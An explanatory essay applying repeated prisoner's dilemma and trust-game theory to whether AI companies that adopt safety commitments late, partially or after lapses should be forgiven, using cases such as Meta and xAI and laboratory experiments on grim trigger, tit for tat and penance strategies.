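# Forgiveness or permanent punishment for actors who adopt safety commitments late

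## What is the choice between forgiving a late adopter and never forgiving?

In June 2026 Meta was the only major American AI developer that had not agreed to let the federal government examine its most capable models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made testing agreements by August 2024 with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later did the same, as MeriTalk reported. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, relays a New York Times report that the Trump administration was pressing Meta by email to join them. On 29 September Meta and five other companies signed a separate, voluntary White House accord on AI safety, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as a four-point plan focused on independent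 audits and internal controls. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke at the White House about the layers of auditing the companies had accepted and the need to build public confidence in the technology. Meta was therefore asking for public confidence on the basis of the accord, after staying out of the testing agreements longer than its rivals.

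When a company or state accepts a safety commitment late, accepts only part of one, or comes back after breaking one, others must decide how to respond. They can forgive it, letting its new conduct earn the benefits that go to those who committed earlier, or they can treat its old conduct as disqualifying, whatever it does next. The case for forgiving is that an actor with nothing to gain from changing has little reason to change. The case against is that if joining late earns the same credit as joining early, nobody loses anything by waiting. Game theorists have studied both policies, and a range of intermediate ones, for decades. Their terms are useful here because using them requires people to specify when a punishment starts and what would end it.

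### Late, partial and lapsed commitments

A late adopter accepts a safety commitment only after others have done so, or after a period of acting against it. A partial commitment covers only some of what others asked for, or has conditions attached. A lapsed commitment is one that an actor made and later broke, weakened or withdrew.

Talk of a company's "bad record" runs these together, partly because one company can collect all of them quickly. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, as Fortune (2025) notes. The following February it presented a draft safety framework, which drew criticism for covering only models not yet in development, and it then missed its own deadline of 10 May for a final version, according to TipRanks. The final framework from xAI (2025) bears the date 20 August. Soon afterwards xAI released a coding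 model that violated it, as Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. So the draft was partial and the final version late, and the coding model made the commitment a lapsed one. (The missed deadline was arguably a lapse too, since xAI had set the date itself.)

An observer can learn something about an actor's preferences from lateness alone, but not much about its reliability. A cautious company joins late once the evidence convinces it, and an indifferent one once the pressure becomes uncomfortable, so the delay does little to distinguish them. In either case, the observer knows that the actor preferred to stay out on the earlier terms and that something has since changed. If only the pressure changed, the commitment may last no longer than the pressure does.

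The limits of a partial commitment are visible from the day it is signed, so people who read it are not deceived and can see which parts the actor finds burdensome. The problem arises when people who have not read it give full credit for a partial promise. A conditional commitment is not always an evasion. AI Lab Watch, a watchdog that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, argues that when a safety measure is worth taking only if every leading lab takes it, a lab should promise to take it if the others do, and explain what assurance it would accept.

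Of the three records, a lapse is the most informative about whether an actor will keep its next promise, because only a lapse lets an observer compare the actor's word with its conduct. But only actors that make promises can lapse, so an observer who punishes lapses and overlooks refusals makes it safer never to promise anything. Fortune notes that several leading companies promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on their major new models, and that xAI was not publicly among them, though it accepted transparency commitments at Seoul the next year. Had xAI stayed away from Seoul too, it would have broken no commitment of this kind by releasing a model without a safety report.

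### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually study forgiveness in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For example, two AI labs might each be deciding whether to hold back a powerful model for extra safety testing. Suppose holding back costs a lab 2 points in lost business and gives the other lab 8 points, because the other lab can now test its own model without falling behind and faces less risk of an accident that would hurt them both. The payoffs are as follows, with Lab A's first in each pair.

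| | Lab B cooperates | Lab B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A cooperates** | 6, 6 | −2, 8 |
| **Lab A defects** | 8, −2 | 0, 0 |

Lab A scores 2 points more by defecting, whatever Lab B does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if Lab B cooperates, and 0 instead of −2 if Lab B defects. The same holds for Lab B. If they play once and each cares only about its own score, both defect and get 0, although each would have gotten 6 if both had cooperated.

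These numbers come from *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a laboratory experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber with 384 volunteers. Camerer and colleagues later replicated it, according to FORRT's entry of the same name. Of the four sets of numbers the experimenters tried, this one is the most favorable to cooperation, with a benefit four times the cost. In the least favorable set, the benefit was one and a half times the cost. Nobody has measured the real ratio for AI labs, so the points illustrate the logic and aren't estimates.

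### Repetition, punishment and forgiveness

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times and can react to what happened before. Over four rounds, two labs that always cooperate collect 24 points each, and two that always defect collect nothing. A lab that defects four times against a partner that keeps cooperating regardless collects 32 and leaves the partner with −8. The possibility that its partner will react gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

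The strength of that reason depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. Fudenberg and colleagues used it this way, with a 7/8 probability that the game continued after each round. At that value, four rounds of mutual cooperation are worth 6 + 5.25 + 4.59 + 4.02, or about 19.9 points from the start, and endless cooperation is worth 6 ÷ (1 − 7/8) = 48. At a discount factor of one half, the four rounds are worth 11.25 and endless cooperation only 12. A lab that expects to be out of business next year, or so far ahead that it no longer needs anyone, has a low discount factor, so threats about the future will have little effect on it.

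Now suppose that one player is a late adopter that defects in round 1 and then cooperates in rounds 2, 3 and 4, whatever the other player does. The other player, the responder, can follow any of several strategies (C stands for cooperate, D for defect).

| Responder's strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Responder's total | Latecomer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | 22 | 2 |
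| Two tits for a tat | C | D | D | C | 20 | 10 |
| Tit for tat | C | D | C | C | 18 | 18 |
| Tit for two tats | C | C | C | C | 16 | 26 |

Grim trigger means cooperating until the other side defects once, then never cooperating again. The latecomer's three rounds of good conduct do not end the punishment, and thirty rounds would not either. Tit for tat means cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move, so the responder punishes the latecomer's round 1 defection in round 2 and cooperates again in round 3.

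Forgiveness means returning to cooperation after having punished. It can be slow, as in two tits for a tat, where the responder defects twice for each defection and, after a single defection in round 1, cooperates again in round 4. Leniency, by contrast, means not retaliating against a first defection. Tit for two tats is lenient because the responder defects only after two defections in a row. Fudenberg and colleagues took the idea of leniency from their volunteers, many of whom described giving a partner the benefit of the doubt the first time.

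A responder can be lenient without being forgiving. If the latecomer defects in rounds 1 and 2 and cooperates in rounds 3 and 4, a responder playing tit for two tats plays C, C, D, C. A responder playing the lenient version of grim trigger, which defects forever after two bad rounds in a row, plays C, C, D, D. Many people who say they believe in second chances hold something like the lenient grim trigger position. They will overlook one failure but will not take anyone back after two.

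The responder's totals in the table favour harshness only because they assume that the latecomer goes on cooperating while the responder defects against it, and few latecomers would. If the latecomer facing grim trigger gives up after one unrewarded round and defects in rounds 3 and 4, both players end with 6 points, compared with 18 each under tit for tat. The reason to adopt grim trigger is to deter a first defection, and the threat works only if the tempted player cares enough about future payoffs. The latecomer's totals raise the opposite worry, that too much forgiveness rewards lateness. Cooperating from the start would have earned it 24 points, so by arriving late it loses 6 points against tit for tat but gains 2 against tit for two tats.

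In this notation, a late adopter's record is D, D, C, C. A lapsed commitment is C, C, D, D, or C, D, C, C if the actor returns. A responder using grim trigger punishes all of these permanently, so it treats an actor that had promised nothing the same as one that broke its word. A partial commitment does not fit the notation unless we add a third move, half-cooperation. Suppose half-cooperation costs 1 and gives the other player 4. Against a full cooperator, the half-cooperator then earns 7 and the other player gets 2, which is better than being exploited but far less than the 6 it would get if both cooperated fully. A responder using grim trigger has to decide whether half-cooperation counts as a defection, because the theory does not settle it.

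### What each responder can give or withhold

In practice the responder is an advocate, a government or a rival lab, and they hold very different things.

Advocates (campaign groups, independent researchers and prominent critics) have little to offer besides their own judgement. They can praise a company or refuse to, advise safety researchers to work there or stay away, and endorse its proposals or campaign against them. Some grade companies' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. Praise from such groups is valuable only because they sometimes withhold it. AI Lab Watch wants labs to announce their good actions partly so that they get credit, which makes such actions more likely and may lead other labs to copy them. In Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from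 The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Jimmy Pham, programme manager at the Midas Project, another watchdog, warns against letting companies benefit from the reputation that safety promises bring while failing to keep them. The two positions are compatible if advocates give credit for conduct they can check and withhold it for announcements, but that takes more work than blanket praise or criticism.

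Governments control access to markets, public contracts and relief from legal penalties. A European case outside AI safety shows how legal relief can work. In October 2025 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had made it needlessly hard for users to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram, contrary to the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Meta offered changes, including reporting in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted them, made them legally binding and gave Meta four months to comply, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Meta avoided a fine, as Stanciuc reports in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (2026). Unlike advocates, governments can forgive past conduct by waiving a penalty in return for a legally binding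 promise, as the Commission did here. They can also attach legal consequences to a lapse in advance. Drew notes that a California law, SB 53, will require the largest AI companies to abide by their own safety policies.

Rival labs can match a competitor's restraint or refuse to, and they can share or withhold information about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and testing methods. The payoff table fits relations between rival labs best, because each side can gain at the other's expense. Shutting out a latecomer can also do the most damage here to those who do it. Suppose several labs have promised, as AI Lab Watch recommends, to take some burdensome measure once every leading lab agrees to it. If even one leading lab is permanently excluded, the condition is never met and none of them acts.

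### Why advocates and companies are not playing a prisoner's dilemma

The table fits the relation between an advocate and a company badly, because an advocate cannot gain 8 points by betraying a company that cooperates. Mostly the advocate chooses whether to extend trust, and the company then chooses whether to honour it or exploit it. Economists call this a trust game, with the advocate as the investor and the company as the trustee. With the same numbers, both sides get 0 if the advocate withholds trust, and 6 each if the advocate extends it and the company honours it. If the company exploits it, the advocate gets −2 and the company gets 8.

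An advocate therefore has no temptation of its own to resist, so the decision depends on how likely the company is to keep its word. If that probability is *p*, extending trust for one round is worth 6*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* exceeds one quarter. This threshold is low because misplaced trust loses only 2 points. If an undeserved endorsement did more harm, say 18 points because it helped to defeat a law that would have bound everyone, the threshold would rise to three quarters. Much of the quarrel between conciliatory and hard-line campaigners looks like a disagreement about how much harm misplaced trust does. The company's record matters because it changes *p*, and a lapse should usually lower *p* more than a late start.

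Withholding trust also differs from punishment in the strategy table, where the responder earns 8 points in every round in which it punishes a latecomer who keeps cooperating. An advocate who withholds trust forever is safe but earns nothing. In the strict trust game, a company that nobody trusts has no move to make, so it cannot show that it has changed. Real companies are better placed, since they can publish test results or hire outside auditors whether or not anyone gives them credit. The signatories of the White House accord are due to hire such auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. But the company then has to act before it has any assurance of credit, and it has some reason to worry about being exploited too, because an advocate who keeps raising the standard can leave it 2 points worse off with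 nothing in return.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in the advocate's position. Engle-Warnick and Slonim (2006) ran a repeated trust game in the laboratory and found that in most interactions the investors' choices were consistent with grim trigger, while the trustees' play was more varied, as Fudenberg and colleagues report. The game had no random errors, though, and Fudenberg and colleagues point out that without errors many strategies produce identical play. An investor whose trustee never misbehaves makes the same choices whether the investor would have punished for one round or for ever, so the result does not prove that people who extend trust do not forgive.

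## What does a threat of permanent punishment achieve?

If grim trigger deters the first defection, nobody has to carry out the punishment, so its severity does no harm. Whether it deters a tempted player depends on how that player weighs a very high payoff in one round against the payoffs in all later rounds.

### The condition for deterrence

Suppose Lab A plays grim trigger and Lab B knows it. The payoffs are still 6 each for mutual cooperation, 8 for defecting against a cooperator, −2 for cooperating alone and 0 each for mutual defection. The discount factor is δ.

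1. If Lab B cooperates in every round, it collects 6 + 6δ + 6δ² and so on, which adds up to 6 ÷ (1 − δ).
2. If Lab B defects now, it collects 8 in this round. From the next round Lab A defects forever. Lab B's best reply is to defect as well, since cooperating would earn it −2 a round instead of 0. Its total is 8.
3. Cooperating is at least as good when 6 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 8, which means 6 ≥ 8 − 8δ, or δ ≥ 0.25.

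For other payoffs, let T (for temptation) be what a player gets by defecting on a cooperator, R (for reward) the payoff from mutual cooperation, and P (for punishment) the payoff from mutual defection. The same steps give δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P), which is 2 ÷ 8 here. Since the chance of another round never changes, Lab B faces the same comparison in every round, so if cooperating is its best choice in the first round, it remains so in every later round. At a discount factor of 7/8, it compares 48 points for cooperating with 8 for defecting.

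Shorter punishments often deter nearly as well as permanent ones. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a set of lecture notes from Northwestern University, calculates how patient players must be for punishments of different lengths to deter defection, using payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table compares those thresholds with the ones for the two labs. In the middle three rows, both players defect for the stated number of rounds and then cooperate again.

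| Punishment for one defection | Lowest δ that deters, lab payoffs | Lowest δ that deters, lecture-note payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Forever (grim trigger) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Three rounds | 0.253 | 0.544 |
| Two rounds | 0.264 | 0.618 |
| One round | 0.333 | none below 1 |
| Tit for tat | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Tit for tat does as well as grim trigger here because a defector who wants to return must cooperate for a round while the other side defects, and loses a lot in that round. Tit for tat does worse where that loss is small. In an earlier draft, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) calculated that, with the payoffs of a laboratory experiment described below, tit for tat would need a δ of 0.75 and grim trigger only 0.5.

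No punishment in the table deters at a lower δ than grim trigger. Game Theory 101's *Grim Trigger in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that if grim trigger cannot induce cooperation, no other strategy will. The stronger argument for grim trigger is that it can deter defection even when the temptation is unusually large. Suppose that in one round only, Lab B could gain far more than 8 by defecting. At a δ of 7/8, tit for tat deters it from taking a prize of up to 13 points, two rounds of mutual defection deter it up to just under 16, and grim trigger deters it up to 48. A responder who does not know how large the next temptation will be therefore has a reason to prefer the permanent threat.

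A permanent punishment can still fail to deter if it is small in each round. P is the defector's payoff once others punish it, and a single advocate may control little of that. If an advocate's support accounts for a tenth of what a company gains from cooperating, withdrawing it forever lowers the company's payoff from 6 to 5.4 a round. If the company still gains 2 points by breaking its word, the advocate's threat deters it only when δ is at least 0.77.

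### What patient players can sustain

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, gave the general form of this calculation ("supergame" is an older word for a repeated game). It starts from an equilibrium of the single round, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma that is mutual defection. Friedman's result is that patient enough players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to this equilibrium, by agreeing to fall back to it forever if anyone departs from the plan. Falling back is itself an equilibrium, so no player gains by abandoning the punishment alone. (Whether the players would all abandon it together is a separate problem, which Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, took up.)

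The folk theorem goes further. A player's floor is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it replies as well as it can. In the labs' game the floor is 0, because a lab can always defect. According to the theorem, patient enough players can sustain any achievable set of average payoffs that gives every player more than its floor. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves this for players who discount the future and whose threats must be worth carrying out. The proof needs an extra condition when there are more than two players. For two players it does not need permanent punishment, since both players keep each other's payoffs low for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the plan.

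The theorem supports hard-liners less than it first appears to, because it shows that mutual defection and lopsided bargains can last as well as cooperation. For example, Lab A could cooperate in every round while Lab B cooperates in every other one, so that Lab A averages 2 points and Lab B averages 7. At a δ of 7/8, a shared threat of permanent defection would enforce that bargain, because each lab would get 0 after it broke down. A threat of permanent punishment can therefore enforce a partial commitment as firmly as a full one, and the labs have to decide by some other means which one to enforce.

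A lower P lowers the threshold for cooperation, so the harshest credible punishment supports the most cooperation. For example, if a regulator could also take another 2 points a round from a punished lab, P would fall from 0 to −2 and the threshold from 0.25 to 0.2. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988), by the economist Dilip Abreu, showed that players need only one punishment for each player, the harshest that is credible, and can use it after any offence. If the offender resists its punishment, the others start it again.

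This nearly justifies grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma, because permanent mutual defection already holds the offender to the lowest payoff it can be forced to accept. In other games the harshest credible punishment can be short. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2010) quotes an earlier paper by Abreu about firms that collude to restrict output. The best punishment in that setting has two phases, which Abreu calls a stick and a carrot, and the carrot is the most collusive arrangement that the punishment can support. This punishment is more severe than a permanent return to ordinary competition. Firms put up with the stick because the carrot follows, so the severity depends on the promise of readmission.

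All these results also assume that every player knows the penal code from the first round and that nobody ever misreads a move. Under those conditions nobody defects, so the punishment is never carried out and can be as disproportionate as the players like. But an actor that already has a bad record is certain to be punished.

### People who know they face a grim trigger

In most experiments on repeated games, participants have to guess their partner's strategy. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed the guesswork by having people play against a computer they knew was following grim trigger. Participants earned 75 points for mutual cooperation, 30 for mutual defection, 120 for defecting on a cooperator and 15 for cooperating with a defector. The threshold is therefore 45 ÷ 90, or 0.5.

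In the main laboratory sample, 100 students each played 24 games, four at each of six probabilities of another round (0.1, 0.25, 0.33, 0.4, 0.67 and 0.7). They knew the probability, had passed a quiz on the rules, and could see the computer's next move before making their own. A player who wanted only points should have cooperated throughout at the two highest probabilities and defected throughout at the other four.

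First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at a probability of 0.1 to 76% at 0.7. Duffy and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments between human players that cooperation among inexperienced people would have risen only from 45.5% to 56% over the same range. So a known threat seems to make people attend to the future. The theory requires them to switch from defecting to cooperating at 0.5, but more than half cooperated at 0.4, where defecting paid better, and almost a quarter defected at 0.7. Only two students made the best choice every time. Results were similar for 149 online workers, and for 101 students who played longer games in person in 2025.

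Behaviour after the first round bears more directly on late adopters. Of the original students, 52% cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game. Against grim trigger this always loses points, because it earns 15 instead of 30 and cannot change the computer's next move. Some of these choices may have been slips or attempts to test the computer, but 24% of the students made them in three or more games. Other students defected after a run of cooperation, apparently betting that the game was about to end. One of the 2025 students cooperated for five rounds of a game with a 0.85 chance of continuing after each round, then defected. The game ran for 15 rounds, and the student scored 765 points instead of the 1,125 that steady cooperation would have earned.

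So even a perfectly clear and credible threat left many defectors, and some of them tried to return to cooperation. Because the responder was a computer, its refusals hurt nobody on that side of the game. A human responder would have lost the gains from renewed cooperation with each refusal.

### Conduct that came before the norm

The students knew the rule before they chose, whereas many late adopters acted before anyone had stated the norm or the penalty for breaking it.

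Suppose Lab B defects in round 1, when nobody has asked for restraint, and Lab A adopts grim trigger in round 2. If Lab A counts the earlier defection, it will defect forever, so Lab B gets −2 a round for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and it defects. If Lab A counts only what happens from round 2 onward, Lab B gets 48 points for cooperating and 8 for defecting, and it cooperates. The threat is equally severe in both cases, but in the first Lab A will punish Lab B whatever it does, so the threat can't deter it. A responder can therefore combine permanent punishment for future defections with an amnesty for past ones without inconsistency.

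It isn't always easy to say which side of the line an act falls on. xAI missed a deadline it had set for itself, so it knew the norm. Meta's case is less clear. It could see its rivals making federal testing agreements, but those agreements were voluntary. A penalty for staying out could have influenced Meta's choice only if Meta had reason to expect one.

The usual reply is that punishment is also meant for onlookers. Lab B's choice is in the past, but other labs are watching and may learn that conduct before the rules arrive still counts. Game theorists have studied a similar problem as the chainstore paradox, which *Reputation and Repeated Games* credits to Selten (1978). A chain store faces rivals that consider entering its markets one after another. Fighting the first rival might deter the rest. But if everyone knows which market is the last, the store has no reason to fight there, so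 it has no reason to fight in the market before, and so on back to the first. A reputation for ferocity therefore gains it nothing. Fudenberg and Maskin explain that the reasoning changes when players are unsure about each other. If there is a small chance that the punisher would act against its own interest, a self-interested punisher has a reason to keep others believing that it might.

So the reply is persuasive when more cases will follow and nobody knows which will be the last, or when onlookers are unsure how stubborn the punisher is. AI safety probably meets at least the first condition, since more norms are likely to follow the current ones.

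What onlookers learn depends on their own records, though. If Lab C has held back so far and Lab D has not, seeing others shun Lab B after it has reformed gives Lab C a reason to keep holding back and Lab D a reason not to start. In a young industry, many more firms may be in Lab D's position. Onlookers also need to be able to predict what will be punished next time. They learn to avoid recklessness when a company is punished for something any sensible person would have recognised as reckless, but when it is punished for staying out of a particular voluntary scheme, they learn little about which of the next dozen schemes will matter. The argument that punishment deters onlookers is therefore strongest where the harm was obvious at the time, and it weakens the more the offence depends on a rule that did not yet exist.

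### When everyone has already defected

Grim trigger begins by cooperating, which assumes that the players have no history before the first round. In the Northwestern notes' diagram of the strategy, a player who starts defecting never stops, whatever the other side does. If two labs have each defected once and each counts the other's defection, both defect from the start. They earn 0 in every round, although at a δ of 7/8 they could earn 48 each.

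Two labs playing tit for tat would also be stuck after mutual defection, but either could restore cooperation. If Lab B cooperates for two rounds in a row, it loses 2 points in the first, and Lab A then copies it. Both cooperate from the second round on, and Lab B's total is −2 + 42 = 40. Under grim trigger, Lab B would lose the same 2 points in the first round, but Lab A would keep defecting.

The problem gets worse with more players, since one permanent exclusion can block a joint commitment. Anyone who applies grim trigger to a field where actors have already defected must therefore pick a date from which to count defections. This amounts to an amnesty for everything earlier, but without a start date there may be nobody left to cooperate with.

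### A short future or a decisive prize

All these threats work by taking away future gains, so they weaken when there are fewer future gains to lose. They fail completely when everyone knows which round is the last. No punishment can follow a defection in that round, so both players defect. Since both will defect in the last round, a defection in the round before can't be punished either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Constant defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a fixed and known end, whether the players threaten to punish forever or for one round.

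Cooperation between real people does not unravel so completely. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, report that in earlier experiments with ten-round games, most experienced players cooperated at first, began to stop around the fifth round and rarely cooperated after the eighth. In their own experiment, pairs of students played for 60 seconds with a visible clock. When players could switch at any moment, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% for most of the payoffs tried. It was less than half that when they could move only eight times in the minute, and close to zero when they chose once. All three versions lasted equally long, so the difference came from how quickly one player could respond to the other. A lab that can finish and deploy a powerful system before its rivals notice is in a situation close to the single-choice version, however many years the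 rivalry lasts.

In games with an uncertain end, players cooperate more when another round is more likely. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games that ended at random with games of fixed length and found that the prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunism, much as theory predicts. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that cooperation declines as players gain experience if the chance of another round is too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

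Grim trigger also loses most of its advantage over milder strategies when the game is likely to end soon, because a permanent punishment then lasts hardly longer than a brief one. When δ is 7/8, grim trigger could deter a single prize of up to 48 points, and tit for tat could deter one of up to 13. When δ is 1/2, the game will probably be over in two rounds, and these limits fall to 12 and 10.

A single decisive prize has much the same effect. At a δ of 7/8, cooperating forever is worth 48 points, so no threat to withdraw cooperation can deter a lab from taking a prize of 50. The limit is lower if winning also makes the lab less dependent on others. Suppose the prize lets it earn 5 points a round while everyone punishes it. Permanent punishment then takes away only 1 point a round, worth 7 in total, and grim trigger deters a prize of no more than 13 points. If labs believe that the first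 to build some system will no longer need the others, a threat to shun the winner afterwards will not do much to hold them back. Measures that apply before the prize is won, such as inspection or legal limits on the work itself, might.

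## What happens to permanent punishment when moves are misread?

The calculations so far assumed that every player does what it intends and that the others see it correctly. Real companies and governments make mistakes of both kinds. A lab can miss a reporting deadline because the one employee tracking it resigned, and a newspaper can report a breach that never took place. Game theorists call such errors noise. They do the most damage under grim trigger, because a player using it permanently punishes an accident as if it were a betrayal.

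### The cost of errors under grim trigger

Suppose in every round each lab's move has a 1/8 chance of turning into the opposite move. Each lab sees what the other did but not what it intended. The payoffs and the 7/8 chance of another round stay the same. Fudenberg and colleagues used these numbers in one of their treatments.

Two labs that both mean to cooperate now average 5.25 points each in a round instead of 6. Two that both mean to defect average 0.75 instead of 0, because one of them sometimes cooperates by accident. Under grim trigger, cooperation survives a round only if neither move goes wrong, and the chance of that is 7/8 × 7/8, or about 0.766. In the other 23.4% of rounds at least one lab defects by accident, and both then mean to defect for the rest of the game. (In this version of grim trigger a lab also stops cooperating after its own defection, since it knows that the other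 lab is about to stop.)

1. After a breakdown, each lab expects 0.75 points a round, which is worth 0.75 ÷ (1 − 7/8) = 6 in total.
2. Call the value of the game while cooperation lasts V. It equals this round's 5.25 points plus 7/8 of what follows, so V = 5.25 + 7/8 × (0.766V + 0.234 × 6).
3. Collecting terms gives 0.33V = 6.48, so V is about 19.6.

Without errors, each lab would expect 48 points. The accidents alone explain little of the difference. If both labs overlooked every accident and always meant to cooperate, each would expect 5.25 × 8 = 42 points, so the accidents lower each lab's expected score by 6 points and the punishments that follow lower it by more than 22. The game lasts eight rounds on average, and the labs mean to cooperate in only about three of them.

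Errors also reduce the largest one-off prize that grim trigger can deter a lab from taking, from 48 points to about 13, because the cooperation the lab would forfeit is worth much less.

### Price wars that end

The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled a similar problem in 1984, in which firms collude to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others sell. The price falls when a rival secretly sells more than its share, but also when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a set number of periods and then go back to colluding, without trying to establish who was at fault.

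If price wars last long enough to deter cheating, no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every war, and the firms know it. They still have to fight each war, because a firm that expected its rivals to blame every low price on weak demand would start to cheat.

The two labs can do the same, with any defection by either lab leading to a fixed number of rounds in which both defect before both cooperate again. With an error rate of 1/8, each lab expects 35.9 points if the punishment lasts one round, 32 if it lasts two, 29.4 if it lasts three and 19.6 if it never ends. One round is enough to deter a deliberate defection at these payoffs, so a longer punishment lowers both labs' scores for no benefit unless one of them is more tempted than usual to defect. For safety commitments, this is a reason to respond to every apparent lapse, even one that was probably an accident, and to decide in advance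 when the response will end.

*Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2018) reports that case studies of cartels and recent theory both suggest repeated communication is key to stable cooperation when signals are noisy.

### Penance

Penance puts the loss on the offender, whereas a price war hurts the injured party just as much. *It's Payback Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2022) studies a simple version of penance called Payback. Both players start by cooperating, and what each does next depends on the last round.

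| What happened while both were cooperating | What the rule prescribes |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated, or both defected | Cooperate |
| Only the other player defected | Defect until the other player cooperates, then return to cooperation |
| Only this player defected | Cooperate while the other player defects, do not retaliate, then go on cooperating |

If both defect at once, each has wronged the other and the wrongs cancel out. If an error spoils the offender's attempt to make amends, the offender tries again in the next round.

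The next table shows the moves when Lab B defects by accident, with Lab A's move first in each pair. The expected totals and thresholds come from Bigoni and colleagues.

| Rule both labs follow | Lab B's accident and the next three rounds | Expected total, error rate 1/16 | Expected total, error rate 1/8 | Lowest δ that sustains the rule, error rate 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penance | CD, DC, CC, CC | 42.9 | 38.8 | 0.36 |
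| Tit for tat | CD, DC, CD, DC | 35.2 | 30.6 | none |
| Grim trigger | CD, DD, DD, DD | 25.7 | 19.6 | 0.37 |

Under penance, Lab A scores −2 in the round of the accident and 8 in the round after it, and Lab B scores 8 and then −2. Each ends up with 6 points from two rounds instead of 12, and then the matter is closed. Lab B gains nothing by having such accidents on purpose. Counting the second round at 7/8, it would get 6.25 points from the pair of rounds instead of the 11.25 it would have earned by cooperating. (Lab A, for its part, has a reason to insist on penance instead of pardoning Lab B at once, since it scores 8 in that round and not 6.)

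Even with errors, grim trigger deters a little more than penance. It can deter a one-off prize of 13 points, compared with about 9 for penance. But each lab's expected score is 19 points lower under grim trigger.

After an accident, two labs playing tit for tat fall into a cycle, each retaliating for the other's last retaliation, until another error happens to break it. This is why tit for tat is not an equilibrium here. If Lab B slips, Lab A can retaliate and start the cycle, which is worth about 26.7 points to it if no further errors occur, or it can overlook the slip and return to earning 6 points a round, which is worth 48. A sensible Lab A would not carry out the punishment its rule requires. Bigoni and colleagues find that this problem persists at every discount factor.

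When the benefit of cooperation is smaller, the choice of punishment can decide whether cooperation is possible at all. With a benefit only one and a half times the cost and an error rate of 1/8, grim trigger needs a discount factor of at least 0.91, while penance needs 0.85. The experiment used 0.875, so penance can sustain cooperation there and grim trigger cannot. Fudenberg and colleagues had concluded that constant defection was the only equilibrium in that treatment. Penance is a counterexample, though a narrow one, since a player who cooperates expects 6.47 points and one who defects once and then makes amends expects 6.42. In some prisoner's dilemmas with other payoffs and only a little noise, grim trigger has the lower threshold.

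Evolutionary theorists call a nearly identical rule contrite tit for tat, in which a player who defected without provocation accepts one retaliation without answering it. Both rules depend on the players agreeing about what happened. Suppose Lab A wrongly believes that Lab B defected, and punishes it. Lab B knows that it cooperated, so it sees the punishment as an unprovoked defection and punishes Lab A in turn. The labs are back in the tit-for-tat cycle, and each thinks the other started it. In disputes about safety commitments, a company is often convinced that it kept its word while its critics are convinced that it didn't, so penance would need someone both sides trust to establish the facts.

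### Forgiving by chance, and Axelrod's tournaments

Generous tit for tat avoids that difficulty because it does not require anyone to admit fault. The player cooperates after the other side cooperates, and cooperates with probability *g* after the other side defects. If *g* is too large, the other side can take advantage of it.

Suppose that Lab A plays this way and both labs value the next round as much as this one. If Lab B defects, it saves 2 points now. In the next round, Lab A cooperates with probability *g* instead of 1, so Lab B loses 8 × (1 − *g*) points on average. Lab B gains nothing by defecting as long as 8 × (1 − *g*) is at least 2. Lab A can therefore set *g* as high as 0.75, forgiving three defections out of four on average.

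The limit falls to 0.71 when the next round comes only with probability 7/8. It falls to 0.62 when each move also has a 1/8 chance of error, because accidents weaken the connection between what Lab B does and how Lab A responds. Two labs that both forgive at this rate expect 40 points each, slightly more than under penance and close to the 42 they would get by overlooking everything. But at exactly 0.62, a lab that always defects also expects 40 points, and it leaves the generous lab with −2.5. A lab that suspects there are many such partners should forgive less often.

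A player using win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they didn't. After an accident, both defect once and then cooperate again. Two labs playing this way expect about 35 points. The rule does badly against a constant defector, because the player goes back to cooperating after every round of mutual defection and loses 2 points each time.

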